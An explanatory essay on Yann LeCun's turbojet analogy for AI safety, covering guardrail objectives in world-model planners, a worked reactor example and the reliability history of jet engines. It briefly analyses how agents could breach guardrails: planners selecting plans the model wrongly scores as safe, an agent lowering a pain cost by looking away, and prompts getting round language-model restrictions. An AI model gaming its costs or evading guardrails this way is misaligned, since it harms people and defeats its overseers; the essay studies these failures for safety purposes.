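# The turbojet analogy for AI safety: reliable engineering and safe systems

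## The turbojet argument and the terms it uses

In the turbojet analogy, the computer scientist Yann LeCun compares advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with the jet engine, a complicated and potentially lethal machine that engineers made reliable over several decades by building it, testing it and correcting the design when something broke. He expects AI to become safe in the same way, and concludes that nobody has to solve AI safety in advance. The main objection comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents happen in large technical systems. Its best-known figure, Nancy Leveson, developed an accident model called STAMP, which attributes accidents to inadequate control over a system's behaviour. In her view, a flight can be unsafe even if its engine is reliable.

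LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and a professor at New York University, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Hinton and Bengio both fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity, but LeCun does not, and the jet engine is one of his favourite examples for explaining why.

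### LeCun's statements from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 LeCun spoke to invited reporters about his research. According to the BBC's report, which 21st Century Chronicle reprinted, he argued that people fear AI because they cannot imagine how anyone would make it safe. He compared this to asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Turbojets eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe", he said, and AI would too. Elsewhere he has written of turbojet safety in 1920 and airliner safety in 1890 to make the same point, that arguments about safety mechanisms for human-level AI are premature until somebody has a credible design for it.

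A month later, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue what people want it to. LeCun wrote on Twitter that people can't simply solve this problem, just as they can't simply solve safety for turbojets, cars, rockets or human societies. "Engineering-for-reliability is always a process of continuous & iterative refinement," he added.

In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, LeCun used the comparison to answer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that a superintelligent machine with a slight flaw would escape human control as soon as it was switched on. LeCun said engineers do not work that way, and that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people aboard without testing it. In response to people who list the ways AI could go wrong, he said that imagining hundreds of ways for a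 turbojet to blow up takes little skill, while designing a reliable one takes real talent. He conceded that this design work has not begun for superintelligent AI.

LeCun gave the fullest statement of the argument in March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Fridman asked whether the rules that LeCun wants to build into AI could have unintended consequences. LeCun said that of course they could, and that he expects no single solution and no mathematical proof of safety. He expects engineers to put guardrails in, and to correct them when the system does something unexpected because a guardrail was wrong. He compared this to the development of turbojets, which run at very high temperatures, sometimes for twenty hours at a time, and carry people halfway round the world on two-engine aircraft. He said that decades of fine-tuning made this possible, not a general principle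 of turbojet safety. He also said that General Electric and the French engine maker Snecma have no separate group that specialises in turbojet safety, because the whole design effort is already about safety. He concluded that AI likewise needs no specific provisions to make it safe, only better AI systems.

In *Steering the future of AI* (Digital Watch, 2025), the transcript of a public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, LeCun said that the likelihood of some AI system doing something dangerous to at least some people is about the same as the likelihood that the next jetliner you board will blow up. Taken literally, this compares a single flight with every AI system in the world. If one flight in ten million ends in disaster, a passenger can ignore the risk, but the chance of at least one disaster over ten million flights is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^(10⁷), or about 63 percent. LeCun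 may have meant the risk from any one use of an AI, which would make the comparison fair, but he gave no figures for it.

LeCun was still comparing AI to aircraft in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 박 (2026), a reporter at the event, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he claimed that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided that suitable safety standards are in place. Earlier that month, in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called the year's incidents with AI agents "totally preventable".

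### The argument in five premises

LeCun makes this case in interviews and short posts, so the steps lie scattered. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Capable AI arrives gradually.
2. Engineers find its faults at small scale and correct them.
3. A better machine is also a safer one, so AI needs no separate safety discipline.
4. Early errors will hurt some people but will not be fatal to humanity.
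5. Objective-driven AI, LeCun's proposed design, gives engineers something controllable to refine.

If all five hold, AI should become safe roughly as jet engines did.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. "It's not going to be an event," LeCun told Fridman. He expects systems about as clever as a cat or a parrot to come first, and people to learn to build guardrails as they work upwards from there. He also expects no single laboratory to leap ahead, because ideas spread fast. He noted that other groups reproduced AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, within three months. By his account engine makers needed decades, and it is less clear how much time AI developers will have. In March 2024 he thought that the necessary pieces would take at least a decade to put together, and probably much more. By July 2025 he could imagine the field being on a good path to human-level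 intelligence in as little as five years, though he still thought a longer wait more likely.

The second premise depends on the first, because if capability jumped, there would be no small scale at which to look for faults. Gradual progress isn't enough by itself, though, because a fault found in a cat-level system helps the designers of a human-level one only if the two systems fail in similar ways. In his statements, LeCun assumes this more than he argues for it.

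He gives several reasons for the fourth premise, some stronger than others. In 2023 he told the reporters that an AI as clever as a rat would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". Not building it works only if developers notice the danger in time and all of them then stop. He told Fridman that evolution hard-wired the desire to dominate into social species such as baboons and wolves, and that machines will lack it unless somebody puts it there. He added that many groups will be building AI, so well-behaved systems can police any that go rogue. This reason is stronger than the off-switch argument because it does not require every developer to be careful, but it does require the policing systems to be at least as capable as the rogue ones.

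LeCun needs the fifth premise because he told Fridman that critics are right to call large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, uncontrollable. His alternative would choose its actions by predicting their results and minimising a cost function, and it would have to satisfy guardrails. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he asked in Seoul how anyone could make sure that a system acts safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its own actions. LeCun calls his design "safe by construction", but he admitted to Thompson that the choice of objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem".

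The AI systems that people use today are mostly built around language models, so the fifth premise does not yet cover them. Two reports of the Seoul event differ on how well fine-tuning, or further training, can make these models safe. In the account by 박, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models so that they do not give dangerous answers. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese report, he said that users can still get round a model's restrictions with the right prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain it completely. The two remarks are compatible if fine-tuning helps but is not enough. In that case, refining today's models is not the process that he expects to end in safety.

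### Regulation and the cost of learning

The third premise sounds harsher in the podcast than elsewhere. In one Twitter post, LeCun wrote that developers of every new technology make a prototype, try it on a small scale, deploy it in a limited way, fix the problems and only then deploy it widely. At that point, he wrote, governments regulate it and set safety standards. He told the reporters in 2023 that he was not against regulation, but that each application needed its own rules, with different ones for cars and for medical scans.

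Thompson challenged LeCun on this point, saying that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, while AI has next to no regulatory structure. LeCun denied that the difference was large. He replied that an AI that reads medical images or helps drive a car must already pass careful testing and get a government agency's authorisation, and that chatbots are not subject to such rules because the risk of major harm from them is small.

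This more generous version is the better argument. The aviation record that LeCun admires was achieved in a regulated industry, and an analogy that omits the regulators omits part of the reason for that record. The same is true of his own favourite success story. In the conversation with Manyika, he credits automatic emergency braking, which relies on the kind of neural network he helped to invent, with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions in Europe. This is a good example of better AI making people safer, but he also mentions that the systems are mandatory there, so a law helped to put the networks into the cars.

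In both the generous and the harsher version, standards come after wide deployment, once there is experience to base them on. In aviation, some of that experience consisted of crashes. Directly after LeCun's remarks on turbojets, TIME's editors inserted a note that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. LeCun would probably not dispute this. He has written that small mistakes in AI could harm "some people", much as road and air accidents do, without threatening the survival of the species. The note therefore doesn't contradict his fourth premise, but it does illustrate how much harm "some people" can cover, even with a technology now widely considered a success.

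### Reliable and safe

Four definitions are needed before going further, and an electric kettle will serve for all of them.

Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification says, for a stated time under stated conditions. A kettle is reliable if it boils the water and clicks off at every use, in an ordinary kitchen, for the five years its maker promises. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, such as death, injury or serious damage. A household is safe from its kettle if nobody gets scalded. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some foreseeable conditions in its surroundings. A kettle just off the boil with its cord hanging over the edge of the worktop is a hazard in a home where a toddler might pull the cord. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, procedures and rules that build, run and oversee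 it. For the kettle, that includes the parent who pushes the cord back, the manufacturer that chose the cord's length and any standard that limits it.

If the toddler does pull the cord, the kettle has still worked perfectly. It boiled the water and switched off, and making it more reliable would not have helped the child. Conversely, a kettle with a dead heating element is unreliable but scalds nobody.

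LeCun tends to use "safe" and "reliable" interchangeably. In his Twitter post of July 2023, he presents safety as the problem and, one sentence later, engineering for reliability as the remedy. With Fridman, he asks how turbojets became "unbelievably reliable", answers that decades of work went into making them safe, and then says that "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet, so a more reliable one". With Thompson, he attributes the tiny chance that a jetliner blows up to long work on the reliability of engines and aircraft. He often substitutes turbojets for airliners as well. In the TIME interview, he begins with airliners, which took decades to become "super safe", and within a few sentences explains how hard it is to design a reliable turbojet. An airliner in service is a sociotechnical system that includes pilots, mechanics, controllers and an airline's timetable, with the turbojet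 as one component.

Some of this is just how people talk in interviews, and it does little harm when the subject is an engine by itself. An engine's specification requires it to keep producing thrust and stay in one piece, so an engine that meets its specification avoids most of the ways an engine can hurt someone. LeCun could similarly argue that once the guardrails are part of an AI system's specification, a system that reliably meets the specification is safe. That argument works to the extent that the guardrails cover every hazard, including those that arise from what users and companies do with the system, and LeCun himself expects the guardrails to be wrong at first.

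System-safety engineers object that reliability is a property of components, while safety arises from how machines, users, organisations and rules interact. They argue that people can therefore die in an accident even when every component works as specified. If they are right, decades of refinement could make AI extremely reliable and still not prevent many of its worst accidents.

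## How guardrail objectives are meant to make an AI controllable

The turbojet argument assumes a machine whose faults engineers can find and correct, and LeCun does not think a language model is one. Part of his reason is that a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's output has a probability e of making the answer incorrect. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 percent of the time. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, which is too pessimistic for models that check and revise their own drafts.

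LeCun's alternative doesn't depend on the formula, though. He wants safety to come from how a system chooses its actions rather than from training it afterwards to behave acceptably. In Seoul in October 2026, he applied this idea to the year's security incidents with AI agents. According to 金融界, he said the incidents had exposed flaws in existing protections, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks.

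### How the agent chooses an action

The architecture comes from LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper that assembles mostly older ideas into one agent. The most complex part is the world model. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, LeCun defined it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. The agent makes a decision as follows:

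1. Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state.
2. The actor, which does the planning, proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the simulation and scoring until it settles on a cheap plan.
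6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, then observes the result and plans again.

This is model predictive control. As LeCun points out, predictive models have been standard in optimal control since the 1950s, and the main difference in his version is that the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function. That history gives the proposal a better-established basis than most plans for safe AI. Learning the model also adds a new risk, because engineers can check the equations of a hand-written model one by one but can't do this with a large neural network.

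The cost module combines intrinsic costs, which engineers write by hand, with a trained critic's estimates of what those costs will be later. In a robot, the intrinsic costs might register excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. Learning cannot change them, and LeCun insists on this so that the agent's behaviour does not drift towards something bad. In the Harvard lecture, he called immutable terms that ensure safety "guardrail objectives" and applied them to every state on the predicted path to the goal.

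Written out, the planner looks for the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that minimise

F = C(sₙ) + Σᵢ wᵢ · [Gᵢ(s₁) + Gᵢ(s₂) + … + Gᵢ(sₙ)], where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).

Here C is the task cost, which measures how far the final state lies from the goal. Each Gᵢ is a guardrail cost, which is zero when a state is acceptable and positive otherwise, and wᵢ is its weight. Pred is the world model. Only s₀ is observed. The formula scores predicted states, so a plan with a guardrail cost of zero may still be unacceptable if the world model's predictions are wrong.

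### A reactor with a 180 °C limit

In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun lists industrial processes among the things that a world model could help to control.

 The example that follows is invented.

An agent runs a batch chemical reactor that must not exceed 180 °C. Its task objective is to minimize the length of the batch, and its guardrail objective penalizes only temperatures above the limit. Plan A takes 4 hours with a predicted peak of 178 °C, and Plan B takes 5 hours with a predicted peak of 165 °C. Neither plan is penalized, so the agent picks A because it is faster. But the world model's prediction for A is 5 °C too low, so the real peak is 183 °C.

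With a margin of 10 °C, the agent accepts only plans with a predicted peak of 170 °C or less, so it rejects plan A and picks plan B. Even with the same 5 °C error, the reactor reaches only 170 °C, but each batch takes one hour longer.

Engineers can correct this kind of fault through iteration. The log records a prediction of 178 °C and a measurement of 183 °C, so they can tell which module was wrong and by how much. They can retrain the world model, add the margin, and run the old plans through the corrected agent to check the repair. Whether 183 °C hurts anyone depends on the rest of the plant and is a question for hazard analysis. When a language model gives a dangerous answer, engineers rarely have such an obvious place to look for the fault.

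In the same example, the agent's choice can also depend on whether the guardrail is a penalty or a hard constraint. Suppose it is a penalty of 0.1 hours for each degree above 180 °C, and the search finds a plan C that takes 3 hours with a predicted peak of 184 °C. Plan C's total is then 3.4 hours, less than plan A's 4, so the agent picks it even though the world model predicts a breach. At a penalty of 1 hour per degree, plan C's total is 7 hours and the agent rejects it. Raising the penalty makes breaches rarer, but with any finite penalty, a large enough time saving can outweigh a small enough breach. A hard constraint instead removes every plan with a predicted peak above 180 °C before the agent compares totals. If no plans remain, the agent needs something safe to do without one, such as cooling the reactor and stopping the feed.

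LeCun has described guardrails both as penalties and as constraints. In his 2022 paper they are penalties, because the cost function is a weighted sum. In the Digital Watch transcript he describes them as constraints, saying that the system can only accomplish its objective "subject to the guardrails". The safety claim needs them to be constraints, but even a constraint can allow some failures. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) uses a standard definition in which a constraint limits the expected total of a cost. A reactor that overheats in one batch out of a thousand can satisfy such a constraint if the limit is high enough.

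Neither a penalty nor a hard constraint at 180 °C would have stopped plan A, because its predicted peak was below the limit.

### Where the guardrails can fail

A constant error of 5 °C is easy to correct. Errors that vary from plan to plan are worse, because the planner tends to select plans whose temperatures the model underestimates. Suppose the reactor model is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the search finds 1,000 very fast plans that would all actually peak at 185 °C. The model will predict a peak below 180 °C for about 48 of them. These pass the guardrail, and since they are fast, the planner is likely to choose one of them. This can happen even when the planner works as designed, because it looks for fast plans that the model scores as safe, and an unsafe plan wrongly scored as safe is often fast.

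A more thorough search will find more such plans, so a better planner can make an agent less safe if the world model stays the same. This is a problem for LeCun's premise that better AI is safer AI. Improving the world model helps, but it needs to be accurate on the plans that the search selects, and a low average error on ordinary data doesn't guarantee that.

LeCun has an answer to part of this. His 2022 paper lists many sources of uncertainty, including chaotic processes, incomplete sensors and too little training data, and suggests choosing plans that keep both the average cost and its variance low. In the Harvard lecture, he added that an agent can plan for the worst case. If the reactor model had an error band of ±5 °C, a worst-case planner would score plan A at 183 °C and reject it.

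This caution conflicts with another of his ideas. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that future systems should estimate how reliable their predictions are, and that when the outcome of an action is uncertain, "you should take the action, observe the result, and correct your model". He calls this a form of curiosity, like that of babies who learn about gravity by throwing toys from a high chair. But an agent that followed this rule in a reactor near its limit would run the doubtful batch to find out what happens. A designer would have to confine curiosity to simulators, or to states with plenty of room for error.

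The temperature example also makes guardrails look easier to write than they usually are, because a thermometer can measure temperature and a chemist can say what level is dangerous. LeCun's examples of hard-wired drives include finding human pain unpleasant, which is much harder to put into a formula. The cost would be computed from the state that the agent's perception estimates or its world model predicts. If the cost falls whenever the agent perceives less pain, the agent can lower it by turning its camera away from an injured person. Engineers could fix that case once they had thought of it or seen it happen, but they would still have to look for others.

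One of the main complaints in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online essay written soon after LeCun's 2022 paper, is that he mentions cost terms for safety guardrails without specifying what they are. One reader commented that the paper has humans write the basic drives directly but does not discuss how hard it is to specify what humans value.

A guardrail also cannot act on something that the agent's internal state leaves out. LeCun's preferred way to learn a world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel. Training pushes the summary to drop details the model can't predict. This is usually sensible, since driving down a road doesn't require predicting the motion of every leaf. But safety sometimes depends on a detail that is hard to predict, such as a hot spot near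 the reactor wall.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) tested this kind of failure. Its controllers use a learned world model and a classifier that labels the model's internal states as safe or unsafe. The experiments showed that such controllers can act unsafely when the internal state lacks a variable that the constraint depends on. More planning does not help, because the controller cannot distinguish plans that pass through the hot spot from plans that avoid it.

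The weights in the formula come from the configurator, the module that prepares the others for the task at hand. It could therefore disable even an immutable guardrail by setting its weight to zero. LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic costs could make the basic drives, including guardrails, hard to control, and suggests that the configurator adjust only simple weights. But he also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal, and leaves open how it would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals. The natural fix is to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights. A person would then have to change the limit when a plant needs 190 °C for a cleaning cycle, which seems reasonable.

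The paper also describes a faster mode of action. Planning takes a lot of computation, so the agent can train a separate network to imitate the planner's choices and then act directly on that network's output. In this mode the agent acts without consulting the world model or the cost module, so the guardrails affect its behaviour only through what the network has learned from earlier plans. The network can imitate the planner badly in situations it has not met, so LeCun's objection to fine-tuned language models applies here too.

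*Safety Implications* argues that the design's explicit planning would make an agent much easier to understand, provided that people can decode the world model's internal states. They could then check a plan for catastrophic outcomes before the agent carries it out. The paper's broader concern is that most safety-relevant properties would emerge from how the modules interact, so nobody could predict from the simple built-in drives whether the resulting behaviour would be safe. It concludes that outcomes would depend mostly on how much power the people deploying the agent give it, how far ahead they let it plan and how well they check its plans.

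That claim goes too far for a narrow agent, because engineers can predict fairly well what a temperature limit will do to a reactor's schedule. The claim is more convincing for an agent with several drives and broad access to the world. Another reader replied that the most important factor is still whether the agent is trying to bring about a catastrophe, and that designers choose its drives and its training environment. The essay also questions whether the modules will stay separate. If developers train them together, the world model or the configurator might start to learn policies of its own, and the labels on the diagram would no longer describe what each part does.

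### When "safe by construction" is true

LeCun's claim can be stated exactly. Let L be the real limit, m the margin, and ε the largest amount by which the world model can underestimate the peak on any plan the search might select. The planner accepts only plans with a predicted peak of at most L − m. The real peak is therefore at most L − m + ε, which is within L whenever m ≥ ε. In the reactor, a margin of 10 °C and a largest error of 5 °C keep the real peak at or below 175 °C.

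For this inequality to make the whole agent safe, some further conditions must hold:

- Every action comes from a plan that passed the check, so the fast mode needs a check of its own.
- Neither the configurator nor anything else can relax the constraint.
- The agent has a safe fallback for moments when no plan passes.
- Staying within the guardrails is enough to avoid every loss that matters.

Under these conditions LeCun is right, and the guarantee is strong. No prompt or search can produce an action that breaks the limit. But the architecture supplies only the logic. Engineers have to get ε and the list of losses from evidence about the real plant, and a mistake in either can make the guarantee fail even though the proof is valid. System-safety engineers doubt the last condition most.

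Nobody can measure ε over every possible plan, so researchers often replace it with a probability. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) does this for a planner with a JEPA world model, using conformal prediction. In its basic form, this method compares predictions with real outcomes on a set of test runs and sets a margin large enough to cover, say, 95 percent of the errors. The guarantee holds for new runs if they resemble the test runs, which is hard to ensure when a planner searches for unusual plans. Even a valid 95 percent guarantee for each batch would allow an average of 15 breaches a year in a plant that runs 300 batches a year.

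*JEPA-Shield* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that a plan with a good predicted safety score may still violate the physical constraint. Its planner, built for robots that work from camera images, makes predictions in the abstract representation and translates them into physical motion. It accepts a plan only if that motion satisfies the constraint with an allowance for error, which serves the same purpose as the reactor's margin.

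### What learned world models can do so far

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes its aim as AI that understands the physical world the way a child or an animal does. The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. In September 2026, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said that it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company therefore has no safety record in service, so the evidence has to come from research papers.

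The best-known of these world models is V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's former colleagues at Meta. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that they trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. It could then control a robot arm without any training for the task, even though none of the data came from that arm. This result supports LeCun's view that machines can learn a good deal about physics by watching.

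Reaching the goal reliably took more work. In January 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* called the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". By the autumn, planners had nearly solved some simpler benchmarks. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 100 percent on moving between two rooms, 98 percent on pushing a T-shaped block into place and 87 percent on handling a cube. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports average success rates between 82 and 100 percent on four benchmarks over ten runs.

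Long-horizon tasks remain difficult. *LeWAM* (2026) raised the success rate from 28.6 to 89.7 percent on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, but only from 10.9 to 46.2 percent on long-horizon tasks. The long-horizon result matters more for an agent that is supposed to foresee the consequences of its actions, because many harmful consequences arrive late.

Results on robot arms have also improved quickly. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a model that represents scenes as separate objects succeeded in 86.1 percent of arm-planning attempts, compared with 35.2 percent for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only the predictor in V-JEPA 2.1 raised its success rate to 58.3 percent, so better prediction accounted for a good part of the gain. *D-JEPA* (2026) raised the success rate on two tasks with a physical robot from 64 to 81 percent with the same planner.

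These numbers are good evidence for iterative refinement, because each team found a weakness in earlier models and reduced it. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because a success rate measures how often the robot reached its goal. It doesn't distinguish harmless failures from damaging ones, and it can include runs that reached the goal by an unsafe route.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured violations directly. Its planner treats safety as a constraint and labels each planning step as certified, infeasible or not converged. In the main comparison, it broke the constraint less often than two common planners given the same computing time, and earned a higher return. Between a fifth and a quarter of its episodes still ended in a violation. The test covered only two tasks, with 30 episodes per configuration, so the exact rate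 is weak evidence about other systems.

Most of the violations followed a plan that the model had flagged as unsafe. The guardrail detected the problem, but the agent had no fallback for such steps. The paper names a fallback controller as a natural next step, which would be an ordinary engineering repair of the sort that LeCun expects. The other violations came without a warning, so a fallback that waits for the model to flag a plan would not prevent them. For those, engineers would need a more accurate world model or a wider margin.

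## How jet engines became reliable

Since the 1940s, engine makers have followed the cycle of failure and repair that LeCun expects for AI. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. In a turbofan, the kind on most airliners, the turbine also drives a large fan at the front. The fan, compressor and turbine are rotors, disks with blades around the rim, and they spin so fast that a broken piece can fly through the engine's casing.

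### From the test bench to the fleet

Engineers first test a new engine on the ground. They run parts and whole engines until something breaks or wears out, take the hardware apart, trace the cause, change the design and run the test again. The engine must then pass a regulator's certification tests. In one, engineers release a fan blade at full speed, and the casing must contain the fragments. In others, they send birds, water and hail into the engine. AirlineRatings describes tests with 4.5 tons of water a minute and three-quarters of a ton of hail in 30 seconds.

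The process continues after an engine passes its tests, because engines in service fail in ways the tests missed. In *Rotor Burst Protection Program*, a study for NASA, Mangano and DeLucia (1974) reviewed US airlines' reports of engine failures in 1972. That year, 121 rotors threw blade fragments, and the fragments escaped the casing in 24 of those cases, although every one of these engines was supposed to contain a lost blade. Pieces of disk, which are heavier, escaped in all six cases where a rotor threw them.

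The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has written the next part of the cycle into law for twin-engine airliners that fly far from airports, which the industry calls extended operations, or ETOPS. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* requires a manufacturer that relies on service experience to list every engine shutdown in the world fleet, apart from planned ones in training, with the engine's history, the phase of flight, the weather and the cause. The manufacturer must also propose a fix for each cause and show that the fix works. The agency makes exceptions where nobody can find the cause, where no fix is technically feasible, or where the fleet's shutdown rate already meets the limit.

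After approval, the manufacturers and the FAA keep monitoring the fleet's engine shutdown rate. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), if the twelve-month average rises above the target, the agency asks the manufacturers how they will bring it down. If it finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct the fault, even if the manufacturer would rather not pay for the fix. It can also withdraw the approval for long flights.

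### The shutdown record

*Engine Failure During Takeoff*, an article in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, gives a rate of about 40 in-flight shutdowns per 100,000 flight hours in the 1960s and less than 1 for current engines. It compares the older rate to every engine failing once a year, which makes sense only if the hours are counted per engine. AirlineRatings gives 90 per 100,000 engine hours for early jets, so the early rate is uncertain by a factor of about two.

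Official counts confirm the fall in shutdown rates. Mangano and DeLucia report 2,854 shutdowns in 19.6 million engine hours for the US fleet in 1972, or about 15 per 100,000 hours. For 2012, the FAA and Aerospace Industries Association's *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit (APU) Related* (2017) lists 334 turbofan shutdowns. Western-built jets averaged about 108 million engine hours a year from 2001 to 2012, which makes the rate about 0.3 per 100,000 hours. The fleets differ, and the later study probably missed some events, but neither problem could explain a nearly fiftyfold difference. Sallee and Gibbons (1998), in *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response (PSM + ICR)*, also found a clear downward trend from 1958.

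The more dangerous failures, in which fragments escape the engine casing, also became rarer, though by less. They occurred 1.53 times per million engine hours in 1972. From 2001 to 2012 the rate was about 0.08, calculated from FAA and AIA figures.

Lower engine failure rates changed where airliners could fly. Under a rule from the piston era, a twin-engine airliner had to stay within an hour of an airport. *EDTO Module 2* (2019), training material from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, rates piston engines as up to 100 times less reliable than today's jet engines. In May 1985, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 767 became the first twin allowed to go beyond that limit to fly directly from St. Louis to Frankfurt, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Old Faithful*.

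A rough calculation shows why regulators let twins fly farther from an airport when their engines shut down less often. If a twin flies for ten hours and each engine fails λ times per hour, the chance that one of the two stops is about 20λ. If the nearest airport is then h hours away, the chance that the other engine also stops on the way is about hλ, so the chance of losing both is about 20hλ². The last column of the table below applies this formula to the FAA's limits.

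| Longest diversion | Highest allowed rate per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million |
| Over 180 minutes (240 in this example) | 0.01 | 1 in 125 million |

At the 1960s rate of 0.4 per 1,000 hours, a twin-engine plane would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing both engines on each flight that took it three hours from an airport. The formula multiplies the rate by itself, so a twentyfold reduction in the rate cuts this risk four hundredfold. European and Chinese regulators have adopted basically the same limits, according to a paper on the ICAO website.

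The limits also seem to have pushed engine makers to improve. Before 1985, the FAA considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, and by 2007 engines had reached 0.01 or lower. The agency credits better designs and aggressive maintenance, which manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets under the ETOPS limit. The FAA is judging its own programme, and the rate was already falling before it began. But the explanation is plausible, because a manufacturer whose engine exceeded the limit couldn't sell it for the most direct ocean routes.

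### Duane's formula for learning from failure

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published a simple description of this kind of improvement. He had plotted the failures of several products during development, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. On logarithmic paper, the failure rate of each fell along a nearly straight line as operating hours accumulated. As a formula, this is

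C(T) = N(T) / T = K · T^(−α)

T is the total number of hours that all copies of the product have run, and N(T) is the number of failures so far. C(T) is therefore the cumulative failure rate, averaged over the whole history. K sets the starting level, and α measures how fast engineers remove causes of failure. If they fix nothing, α is zero and the rate stays constant.

To cut C by a factor of ten, T has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/α). With α at 0.4, a fairly typical value, that is 10^2.5, or about 316. The number of failures is K · T^(1−α), so it grows by 316^0.6, or about 32 times. Take an engine with 10 failures in its first 1,000 hours. By the time its cumulative rate has fallen tenfold, the engines have run for 316,000 hours and failed about 316 times. (The current failure rate is lower than the cumulative one, by a factor of 1 − α, because the average still includes the bad early days.)

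The number of hours and failures it takes to reduce the failure rate depends heavily on α. When α is 0.5, a tenfold cut takes 100 times the hours and 10 times the failures. When α is 0.3, it takes more than 2,000 times the hours and about 215 times the failures. Duane's formula summarises what engineers achieved on past projects, and it gives no reason to expect the next cause of failure to be as easy to find as the last.

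The industry as a whole improved much faster than an α of 0.4 would predict. At that rate, going from 15 shutdowns per 100,000 hours to 0.3 would take about 15,000 times as many hours as had been flown at the start. Even counting only the 19.6 million engine hours that US airlines flew in 1972 as the starting point, that is about 300 billion hours. Western-built jets flew about 2.3 billion hours between 1982 and 2012.

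The most likely explanation is that Duane's curve describes a single design, while the industry kept replacing old designs with new ones that started with lower failure rates. The FAA and AIA sort modern turbofans into generations, each designed using lessons from the one before. Between 2001 and 2012, first-generation engines had 601 uncontained failures per 100 million departures, compared with 19 for the second generation and 17 for the third and fourth combined. Some of the gap between the first and second generations must come from age, since the oldest designs dated from the late 1960s. Still, a thirtyfold difference suggests that engineers can carry much of what they learn from one engine to the next.

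### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

If a certain kind of engine failure occurs at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 percent when λn equals ln 20, or about 3. So if an engine runs for n hours without such a failure, the tightest 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour.

Testing works for moderate failure rates. To show that an engine fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a maker needs 30,000 hours without a failure, which ten engines can provide in a few months. But aviation regulators want failures that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. A hundred engines running day and night would need more than 3,400 years, and even the 2.3 billion hours that jets flew over three decades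 would not be enough.

The FAA normally asks for at least 250,000 engine hours of service before it approves a twin for ETOPS by the experience route. If no engine shut down in that time, the upper bound on the shutdown rate would be 0.012 per 1,000 hours, slightly above the 0.01 required for the longest diversions. An engine that misses the target could therefore still have a good record over the minimum period, so the agency has good reason to examine the cause of each shutdown as well as the count.

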